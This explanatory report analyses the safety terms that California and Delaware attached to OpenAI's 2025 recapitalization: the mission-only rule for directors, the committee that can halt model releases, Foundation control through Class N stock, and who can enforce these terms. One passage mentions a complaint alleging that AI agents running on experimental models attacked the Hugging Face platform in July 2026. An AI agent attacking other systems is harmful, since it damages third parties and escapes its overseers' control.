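# The California and Delaware attorneys general's safety conditions on OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

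## Why could two state attorneys general set terms for OpenAI?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a nonprofit board has controlled it ever since. In October 2025 it completed a recapitalization, which turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Two state attorneys general could have gone to court to try to stop it: Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both agreed not to object, on conditions. Several of those conditions concern safety, including one that lets a committee of the nonprofit's board halt the release of an AI model.

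Charity law let Bonta and Jennings negotiate over how OpenAI's directors should weigh profit against danger. State attorneys general do not normally do this with technology companies, and charity law applied to OpenAI only because its founders had set it up as a nonprofit.

### A charity with a business inside it

The founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware as a nonprofit. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2024). It had no products and relied on donations. It received about $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, plus computing credits from cloud companies.

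In 2019 OpenAI reworded the mission. It now reads: to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." By artificial general intelligence (AGI) the company means a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The line about financial return dropped out. (OpenAI's lawyers and the Delaware attorney general's office have both since dated the AGI wording to the founding itself, while critics went on quoting the older text.)

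The same year, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers illustrated the problem by noting that its 2020 language model, GPT-3, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. The subsidiary could take investors' money, but it capped what investors and employees could earn, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors in writing that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. A first round raised over $100 million, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion.

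By 2024 this arrangement was making it harder to raise money. That December, OpenAI wrote that investors at the scale it now needed wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." Its lawyers added that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the change as necessary, but outside reporting gives the claim some support. According to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025), the Japanese investment group SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion on condition that the restructuring went through.

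### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

Delaware lawmakers created the public benefit corporation, or PBC, in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, it is a for-profit corporation that names one or more public benefits in its certificate of incorporation and aims to produce them. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, as the law firm explains in Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors may consider other people's interests only so far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests. A PBC's directors must instead balance three things:

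- the financial interests of the stockholders
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit in the certificate, which in OpenAI's case is its mission

The statute does not rank the three, and it gives directors broad protection. A director's balancing decision meets his or her duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue over a bad balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

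A Delaware court confirmed in July 2026 that a PBC's directors need not maximize stockholder value even when control of the company changes hands, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that had represented OpenAI in its dealings with Bonta. The case involved MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, which had approved a deal that raised two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, claiming that they would have been paid more under alternatives the directors had passed over.

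Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may put its mission ahead of profit, but hardly anyone can force them to. OpenAI's mission had taken precedence over profit since 2019, so an unmodified PBC would have given the mission less protection than it already had.

### Two kinds of power over a charity

A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors stray from its purpose, and the people it serves are often too many or too scattered to act. State attorneys general fill this gap. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity," based on its mission statement.

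California's attorney general has power over charitable assets. The state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives the office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, holding charities to their articles of incorporation and protecting what they own. The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI opens by citing this authority, and it refers to the sections of the act that cover out-of-state nonprofits doing business or holding assets in California. Those sections cover OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware charity with offices in San Francisco.

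The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* describes a December 6, 2024 letter from Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general. Lamerdin pointed to clauses in OpenAI's own articles under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose," and asked what those assets were worth and how the company meant to transfer them. On this view, a charity that gives up something valuable has to get fair value back, and the proceeds must stay charitable. There was a precedent in Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after it moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s.

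OpenAI never fully conceded Bonta's authority. Its lawyers told him in May 2025 that questions about the scope of his authority, and about whether California or Delaware law governed, were not worth arguing while the two sides were cooperating. They also argued that the health-care cases of the 1990s rested on a statute that covers only nonprofits running health facilities, and they noted that whether early donations had created an enforceable charitable trust was still in dispute in Musk's lawsuit against the company. The parties reached their deal without asking a court to settle these questions. But OpenAI represented in the memorandum that its nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California," the fact that Bonta's jurisdiction depends on.

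Both attorneys general promised not to object to the plan, and their leverage was the prospect of a lawsuit. Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" it. Because investors' money depended on the restructuring, even a lawsuit that OpenAI expected to win would have been expensive, and that probably mattered as much as the details of the Supervision Act.

### From the first plan to the deal

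The pressure on the attorneys general began before OpenAI announced any plan to restructure. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, and OpenAI reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to quit. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, took the episode as proof that the business now ran the charity. On January 9, 2024, it sent Bonta the first of several letters, arguing that OpenAI was no longer operating as a nonprofit.

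News of a restructuring came out in September 2024, and Jennings opened her review on October 9. She hired outside counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Her office says she aimed throughout to keep the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and ensure the nonprofit was treated fairly in both money and access to OpenAI's technology. California's letter followed in December. Within a week, Meta, a competitor, had also urged Bonta to block the change.

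OpenAI published its plan on December 27, 2024. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business," and the nonprofit would take shares in it and hire a staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The post did not say outright that the nonprofit would lose control, but Jennings's office and the plan's opponents read it that way. One of those opponents, the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain, later compared the old and new structures in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The comparison shows why control mattered so much to the attorneys general. Their authority is over the charity, so once the charity held only a minority of the shares, they would have had no way to oversee the company building the models.

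On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets valued, and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI. On May 5, before answering the petitioners, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all and that the for-profit arm would become a PBC under it. Altman and Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and Fortune (2025) reported the move as a reversal. Jennings's office later wrote more bluntly of "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

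OpenAI kept the part of its original plan that would replace the cap on profits with what Altman called "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock." He argued that a cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not now that there were many strong competitors.

OpenAI's lawyers replied to the petition on May 15, ten days after the reversal, so they could say that the petitioners were attacking a conversion that nobody was now proposing. In their letter, they promised that the nonprofit would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time and would have to consent to any sale or change of mission. They described the directors' duties as the standard three-way balance, with no exception for safety. The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues appears in the October documents, so it most likely came out of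 the talks during the five months in between.

On September 5, 2025, after meeting OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Bonta and Jennings sent the company a letter about ChatGPT and young people. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* quotes their "serious concerns." They cited news reports that linked chatbot conversations to recent suicides. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) points out that they also reminded the board that the recapitalization "is subject to review" to protect the nonprofit's mission and its beneficiaries. An ordinary consumer-protection complaint would not have included that reminder. The two officials were treating harm to teenagers as evidence about whether a charity was keeping to its purpose, at a time when the charity needed its recapitalization to pass their review.

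The following week, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, put the nonprofit's future stake at more than $100 billion. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent a day later, urged both officials to reject the plan or, failing that, to direct the payment to an independent charity, but they did neither. OpenAI gave California notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the memorandum of understanding dated October 27, and Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection on October 28. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an investigation of a year and a half and said he had secured protection for the charitable assets, priority for safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

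### Who owns what now

OpenAI closed the recapitalization the same day. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit was now called the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group PBC. The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the PBC's directors; approves safety and security decisions |
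| Place of the mission | Ahead of profit | At best, one interest to balance among three | Sole consideration on safety and security; otherwise one of three |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares, with no mention of the caps | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19%, going by press reports | 26%, plus a warrant |

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Its warrant entitles it to further shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft's stake, diluted from 32.5% by the latest funding rounds, is roughly 27%, which OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's holding at close to $200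 billion. The Foundation gave up its claim to all profit above the caps, and it is hard to tell from outside whether this was a good trade because OpenAI has published neither the details of the caps nor the full terms of the warrant.

The Foundation owns a minority of the PBC, slightly less than Microsoft does. It controls the PBC through a separate class of shares, the Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock.

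## What do the terms require on safety?

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI has 28 numbered paragraphs, and the main safety terms are in paragraphs 8 to 12. Paragraph 8 limits the reasons the PBC's directors may act on when they decide a safety question. Paragraphs 9 to 11 give a committee of the Foundation's board power over what the PBC does, and paragraph 12 concerns risks to teenagers. Several other paragraphs, chiefly 2, 3, 7 and 14, keep the Foundation in control of the PBC, which makes the safety terms much harder to undo.

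### The mission-only rule

Under paragraph 8, the PBC's certificate of incorporation must require directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise." They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest."

This replaces the three-way balancing that Delaware law otherwise requires of a PBC's directors. The legal basis is Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, under which the board runs a corporation except where the law or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A company can use that exception to take a power away from its board, but OpenAI's certificate leaves the power with the directors and limits what they can consider when they exercise it.

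Directors of any PBC may already put safety ahead of profit, so the rule's main practical effect is to stop them from doing the reverse. The rule's validity is somewhat uncertain because the PBC statute has no express exception to the duty to balance interests, and a stockholder could argue that a certificate cannot remove that duty. Even if that argument succeeded, the statute's broad protection for directors would probably cover one who had chosen safety.

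The attorneys general got less than the restructuring's critics wanted. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain had warned that PBC directors would not have to put the mission first unless the certificate changed their default duties. The operating agreement of OpenAI's old for-profit arm put the mission first in every decision, but the new certificate does so only on safety and security. On prices, acquisitions or hiring, directors still balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. In its November 2025 assessment, Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly extend to lobbying. This omission is a weakness because a company can lobby against safety laws that would cost it money.

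The public certificate does not define "safety and security decisions," as Aguilar and Bracy (2026), both members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The memorandum does not define the term either, though a clause in paragraph 8 comes close. It applies the rule to "all actions and decisions" of the Safety and Security Committee's members in that role, and to the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. On a natural reading, anything the committee takes up counts as a safety and security issue. It is much less clear how directors should classify a matter the committee has not taken up. For example, a decision to make a chatbot more emotionally engaging could plausibly be classified either way.

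### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the committee on May 28, 2024, as an advisory body with 90 days to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the company's chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee" under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) reported that Altman had left and that the committee had gained the power to delay launches. In an update for the Paris AI summit the following February, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved.

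The committee already had its main power before the attorneys general set their terms, which is why paragraph 11 is worded to say that it "has and will continue to have" that power. The attorneys general made the power harder to remove and adapted it to the new structure. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the business directly, and a committee of its board could give the company orders. The PBC now has its own board, and a committee of one stockholder's board would not normally have authority over it.

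Paragraph 9 keeps the committee in the Foundation, with the powers that the nonprofit's board gave it in a written consent dated September 15, 2024. These include "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls, for both model development and deployment. The paragraph also requires the Foundation and the PBC to sign an agreement that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization."

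Neither the contract nor the consent is public. OpenAI has to give the contract and any material amendments to Bonta's office, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that the company had disclosed nothing about the approval right, including whether it was still in place. This is a serious gap because the memorandum defines the right mostly by reference to documents and past practice that outsiders cannot check. The word "effective" is also ambiguous. It could mean the PBC needs the committee's agreement before it acts, or only that the committee can object in time to stop it.

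Paragraph 11 lets the committee order steps that reduce a model's risks, or block its release, even if the model has passed the risk thresholds that would normally clear it. OpenAI sets its main thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, and can rewrite that policy at any time. The committee could still block a model that passed a looser threshold, so this power may be the most important in the memorandum. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

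The terms are less clear on whether these powers cover training and the use of models inside the company. The 2024 consent covers "model development," and paragraph 9 ties the approval right to the same subject matter, which suggests that they do. But OpenAI's public descriptions of the committee's practice were about releases, and the only measure paragraph 11 names is halting a release. The PBC's lawyers could argue that halting a release is the strongest measure available and that stopping a training run goes further. The Foundation's lawyers could reply that stopping a run is another way to mitigate a risk.

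A power over releases alone would not have covered the experimental models described in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. The complaint concerns AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. According to the complaint, the agents were running on experimental models, and OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with such models.

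#### Who sits on the committee, and what they get to see

The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the PBC's board. Under paragraph 10, the chair can attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and receives everything the board's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on AI safety and security. OpenAI describes the chair, Kolter, as a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

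If staff do not tell the PBC's directors about a problem, paragraph 10 does not entitle Kolter to hear about it. Paragraph 13 offers another route by requiring the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This right is strong on paper, but it helps only if the committee already knows what to ask for. The agreement that sets out the details is not public.

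The other committee members may sit on both boards. Paragraph 14 required only that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair would serve on the Foundation's board alone (the memorandum calls the Foundation "NFP"). OpenAI's summary described a Foundation director who would "transition" to that role. Instead, in September 2026, the Foundation appointed a newcomer, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and put him on the committee. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a set of mostly critical grades, accepts that his appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. Adding an AI safety researcher arguably helped the committee more than moving an existing director would have, but it did not reduce the number of people on both boards.

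### Control through Class N stock

Under paragraph 2, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors only while it holds the Class N stock. It can also remove them, but the paragraph does not call that power "sole" because, on Not For Private Gain's reading of the certificate, a two-thirds vote of the PBC's stockholders can also remove directors. Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, on the same reading.

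Investors could in theory remove directors they find too cautious, but if every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% against removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote in favor. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

Aguilar and Bracy warn investors that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board through its Class N stock. For safety, this is mostly reassuring, since the Foundation can keep control without needing the share price to rise. But if it sold the stake, it would lose the votes that make it hard for other stockholders to remove directors.

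Paragraph 7 adds a list of things that the PBC cannot do without the Foundation's written approval while the Foundation holds the Class N stock:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its certificate that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some shares tied to acquisitions
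- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

The second item also protects the mission-only rule, because that rule appears in the same article as the mission. Paragraph 3 makes the PBC's mission identical to the Foundation's. Without it, the PBC could have adopted a weaker mission and still obeyed a rule to consider only its mission.

### Teenagers and the Charter

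Paragraph 12 says in a single sentence that OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. The attorneys general had sent a letter about chatbots and suicide less than two months earlier, in September 2025, and the term is surprisingly thin given how strongly they wrote. It lists no measures and sets no standard or deadline. The word "continue" also implies that OpenAI's existing measures count, so it would be hard for OpenAI to breach this term without abandoning such measures altogether.

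Paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI makes an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office who told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got." But the coalition also points out that the promise doesn't legally bind the PBC because it is not in the PBC's certificate.

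### How Delaware's terms compare

The Delaware Department of Justice published a list of eight commitments when Jennings announced her decision. Most of them match California's terms closely.

| Delaware's published list | California paragraph | How California's text differs |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints PBC directors and can remove them | 2 | Lasts only while the Foundation holds the Class N stock |
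| One mission for both bodies; PBC uses the Charter's principles | 3, 4 | Foundation's mission stays the same "as of" the recapitalization, where Delaware has "after" |
| Mission-only rule | 8 | Expressly includes the committee's own decisions |
| Committee stays in the Foundation and can halt releases | 9, 11 | Adds the contract with an approval right |
| Committee's chair stays off the PBC's board but observes it | 10 | No real difference |
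| Foundation has access to the PBC's research, models and staff | 13 | Access is free, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements |
| Two directors, including the chair, serve only on the Foundation's board within a year | 14 | Refers to a "current" director |
| Advance notice of significant governance changes | 11, 19 | Spells out which changes |

Delaware's list is a summary, and it makes the state's deal look more different from California's than it is. Delaware has posted the full Statement of No Objection, and Not For Private Gain found that each of the Statement's first 19 paragraphs has a counterpart in California's. For instance, the term on teenagers is missing from Delaware's list but appears as paragraph 10 of the Statement. The approval right is in paragraph 7.

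The terms that appear only in California's document concern location and have little to do with safety. OpenAI keeps its headquarters in the state (paragraph 1), the Foundation operates and holds charitable assets there (paragraph 6), and California gets notice before either headquarters leaves (part of paragraph 19).

Only in Delaware's list does the mission-only rule cover safety issues related to the OpenAI enterprise "and its technology," and only there is the committee called a "critical decision maker." The words "and its technology" are in neither California's paragraph 8 nor the matching paragraph of the Statement. They show how Jennings's office understood the deal, but relying on them in a dispute would be risky.

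### A disputed release

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model it expects to earn billions of dollars. The model satisfies every risk threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but the committee is still uneasy, perhaps because the model behaved worse in a trial with real users than in tests. The committee wants to delay the release for three months, while the PBC's board wants to release it now.

On paper, paragraph 11 lets the committee halt a release even when the thresholds allow it, and the PBC has promised by contract to respect the committee's approval right. The committee's members act as Foundation directors, who under paragraph 5 owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public. They do not have to prove that the model is dangerous, and the memorandum sets no minimum level of risk for a halt.

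The PBC's directors can still try to change the committee's mind, but paragraph 8 bars them from objecting that a delay would cost stockholders money. They can object that it would be bad for the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that the model will speed up medical research, that a less careful rival will otherwise take the lead, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for safety work. These arguments make the rule weaker than it first looks. The last one treats money as a means to the mission, and nothing in the text clearly rules it out. Jennings's office describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, which would help the committee's side.

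The PBC might instead claim that a dispute is not about safety. If the committee were worried about job losses, for example, the PBC could call this economic policy and go back to balancing competing interests. The memorandum does not name anyone to settle such a disagreement, but the committee would have the stronger argument, since paragraph 8 covers all of its decisions. It would be more troubling if the PBC's managers decided early on that something was not a safety issue and the committee never heard of it.

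The Foundation's full board could also overrule the committee or change its mandate. Boards can normally do this, and neither paragraph 9 nor paragraph 11 forbids it. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so directors who favored a release could vote on whether to narrow the committee's powers. They would have to notify California's attorney general first, and as Foundation directors they would owe loyalty to the mission. The consent or the contract may protect the committee more firmly, but the public cannot tell whether either does.

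If the PBC released the model despite a halt, it would presumably be in breach of contract, and the Foundation could replace the PBC's directors. The power to replace directors depends on the Class N stock, which paragraph 2 allows the Foundation's board to give up. If the board did so, the Foundation would also lose its approval rights under paragraph 7. The mission-only rule and the committee's contract do not depend on the stock, so both would survive at first. But the PBC's board and stockholders could then delete the rule from the certificate without the Foundation's approval, and the committee would be relying on a contract with a company whose directors the Foundation no longer chose. OpenAI plans to list its shares on the stock market, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

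## Can anyone enforce the terms?

Bonta can take the OpenAI Foundation to court if it breaks the memorandum, and Jennings can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect its mission. Hardly anyone else has a clear right to enforce the terms. Even the two attorneys general would find some of the terms awkward to use. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company in July 2026, Bonta sued under unfair-competition and nuisance law.

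### What California can do

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) gives the office regular access to OpenAI. Under paragraph 18, senior PBC staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also supply "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission." The paragraph leaves out the Safety and Security Committee, whose members have no duty to meet the office unless they also sit on the Mission & Strategy Committee.

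Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control of the PBC. Under paragraph 20, the 21 days do not begin until the notice includes all material facts. Bonta's office can also hire experts to review the change and charge the Foundation for the reasonable cost.

Receiving notice of a change does not let Bonta veto it. If he objects, he has three weeks to persuade the Foundation to drop it or find legal grounds to ask a judge to stop it. Paragraph 20 mentions the cost of "making the determination," which sounds like a power to approve or refuse changes, but no other paragraph gives his office that power.

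The notice requirements are weakest for the changes that most directly affect safety. The last column of the table assumes that the Foundation still holds its Class N stock.

| Change | Notice to California | Foundation's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control of the PBC | 21 days | Needed for a sale or similar deal |
| New mission for the PBC | 21 days | Needed |
| Loss or material weakening of Class N rights | 21 days | Needed |
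| Either headquarters leaves California | 21 days | Not on the paragraph 7 list |
| Deletion of the mission-only rule | Unclear | Needed |
| Material change to the committee's authority | "Advance notice," with no minimum | The Foundation's own decision |
| Material amendment of the contract behind the committee's approval right | A copy, "promptly" | Needed, as a party to the contract |

The Foundation could arguably satisfy the "advance notice" requirement by writing to Bonta the day before it cut the committee's powers. It also would not have to pay for experts to study the change, because paragraph 20 covers only changes that need 21 days' notice.

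Paragraph 19 may not cover deletion of the mission-only rule. It applies to "any change to the PBC mission," and OpenAI could argue that deleting a rule about how directors decide does not change the mission itself. The PBC would have to file the amendment publicly in Delaware, so Bonta would find out, but perhaps only afterward.

Paragraph 24 sends disputes between the two sides to San Francisco Superior Court, and the Foundation has consented to that court's jurisdiction, so Bonta does not have to argue about where to sue. The memorandum does not settle whether California or Delaware law applies, a question OpenAI's lawyers had raised in May 2025.

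Under paragraph 27, neither side can end the agreement alone, so OpenAI cannot withdraw from it after listing its shares. But a future attorney general could agree to release OpenAI, and the memorandum does not require a judge's approval or a public announcement first.

Bonta gave up very little in return. He promised not to object to the recapitalization, but in paragraph 28 he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none." Under paragraph 23, the memorandum does not determine either side's rights in other litigation.

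### Weak points in the contract

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and no deadline for fixing one. A judge would have to devise a remedy. Damages would be a poor remedy because California loses no money when OpenAI breaks a safety promise, so Bonta would need a court order requiring OpenAI to do what it agreed to.

It is also unclear whom such an order could reach. The memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries," but its only "Parties" are the nonprofit and the attorney general. Bonta could argue that promises about what "OpenAI" will do cover the PBC too. The PBC could reply that a parent does not normally bind a subsidiary by signing in its own name. While the Foundation holds the Class N stock, a judge could avoid this problem by ordering the Foundation to use its control over the PBC. If the Foundation gave up the stock, Bonta might have a contract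 with a charity that could no longer keep its promises.

The wording of the safety terms also makes them harder to enforce. Under paragraph 8, the PBC's certificate "contains a provision" limiting directors to the mission. On a literal reading, OpenAI kept that promise by filing the certificate. A director who later weighed profit in a safety decision would violate the certificate, which is a matter of Delaware corporate law, but might not breach the memorandum. Likewise, in paragraph 9 the Foundation and the PBC promise to sign a contract giving the committee an approval right, but they do not separately promise there that the PBC will comply with the contract.

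Bonta has a stronger argument under paragraph 11. Under it, the committee "will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, and he could argue that a committee the company ignores has no authority. A judge might also reject the literal reading of paragraphs 8 and 9, because a promise to adopt a rule means little if the company can then disregard it. California law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, which would help Bonta if that law applies.

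Bonta would still have to prove what the PBC's directors had considered. Board minutes are unlikely to record that a director put revenue ahead of safety, and directors can defend revenue as a means to the mission.

Outside groups have asked the attorneys general to go beyond the text. In its *november update*, Not For Private Gain says it expects them to act if OpenAI fails to meet "the letter or spirit" of its agreements. A judge is much more likely to enforce the letter than the spirit. The Economic Security Project has published a call for Bonta to "revisit his agreement" before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and to check whether the Foundation's governance protects its assets from conflicts of interest. The memorandum has no clause for reopening the terms, so Bonta would need OpenAI's consent to new ones. He could probably get it only by threatening a lawsuit that might delay the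 listing.

The best reply to these critics is that Bonta does not have to rely on the contract. He kept his authority over charities, his subpoena power and his power to enforce California's consumer laws, all of which predate the memorandum.

### What Delaware can do

Delaware's terms are conditions on Jennings's decision not to object, and her ability to enforce them depends largely on her role as representative of the Foundation's beneficiaries. She can sue in the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, and argue that the Foundation's directors breached their duties, for instance by letting the PBC ignore the committee. Such a suit avoids many of the memorandum's drafting problems because the directors owe loyalty to the mission whatever the contract says. But judges usually defer to directors, so Jennings would have to show something worse than a poor decision, such as a conflict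 of interest or a conscious disregard of the mission.

Jennings has less power over the PBC than over the Foundation because the PBC is not a charity. Delaware's corporation law lets her ask the Court of Chancery to stop a company from conducting business that its certificate does not authorize, or to revoke its charter for misusing its powers. Revocation would be so drastic for a company of OpenAI's size that the threat is hard to take seriously. Jennings could more realistically put pressure on the Foundation, which can enforce the PBC's certificate as a stockholder and replace the PBC's directors through its Class N stock.

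When Jennings announced her decision, the Delaware Department of Justice quoted her commitment to an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable," especially on safety. Not For Private Gain quoted her describing her office as "not shy to go into the courtroom."

### Who else could sue?

Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders need to own 2% of an unlisted PBC to challenge how its directors balanced competing interests. When the recapitalization closed, 2% of OpenAI was worth about $10 billion, based on the value implied by the Foundation's stake. Once the company lists its shares, owning $2 million worth will be enough. Critics fear that a listing will increase the pressure for profit, but it would also allow far more people to sue.

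The threshold may not apply to lawsuits over the mission-only rule. Section 367 covers lawsuits "to enforce the balancing requirement," and the rule replaces balancing on safety issues. A stockholder could argue that a lawsuit over the rule is an ordinary claim that directors violated the certificate. Even a small stockholder can bring such a claim after meeting the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf. OpenAI could answer that any dispute about which interests directors may weigh is a dispute about balancing, but the statute's wording favors the stockholder.

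Few stockholders would want to bring such a case, though, because the rule is meant to stop directors from putting stockholders' financial interests first. The most likely exceptions are the Foundation and investors who buy shares in order to sue.

Members of the public have almost no means of enforcing the terms. Under the PBC statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they have an interest in its public benefit. Charity law generally leaves enforcement to the attorney general, partly because anyone could otherwise sue a charity for "all of humanity." The memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce it, and courts usually treat the public as only incidental beneficiaries of a government contract.

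In California, the attorney general can authorize a private person, known as a relator, to bring a charity case, but the decision is still Bonta's. The *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, which asked Bonta to act against OpenAI, cites a 1999 California appeals case to argue that he is "authorized and required" to make sure charitable assets serve their purpose, but courts rarely order a prosecutor to bring a particular case. Someone injured by an OpenAI model could sue for compensation, but that suit would not seek to enforce the committee's decisions.

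Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI offers little guidance on who can enforce the terms. He sued as a co-founder and donor, claiming that his own contributions came with conditions, which most people could not claim. A federal judge refused him a preliminary injunction in March 2025, seven months before the memorandum existed, so that ruling could not have decided who may enforce it. Law360 lists filings in the case from both attorneys general, a motion to dismiss from California's and a friend-of-the-court brief from Jennings.

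### If OpenAI released a model anyway

If the PBC released a model that the committee had ordered it to hold back, the Foundation could act fastest, using its contract and its power over the PBC's directors to get the model withdrawn. OpenAI could cut off access to a model that runs on servers it controls, but if it had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, nobody could recall the copies.

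The memorandum does not expressly require anyone to tell Bonta that the committee has ordered a halt, or that the PBC has ignored one. He might hear of it at a quarterly meeting, up to three months later. The duty to supply "timely information" could cover such notice, but it is vague.

If the Foundation did nothing, Bonta could ask the San Francisco court for an emergency order based on paragraph 11, and Jennings could ask the Court of Chancery for one based on the directors' duties. Judges would consider who is likely to win and what harm waiting would cause. The committee's decision would be good evidence of harm because it came from inside OpenAI. At first, either official could probably expect no more than a temporary withdrawal while the court heard the case.

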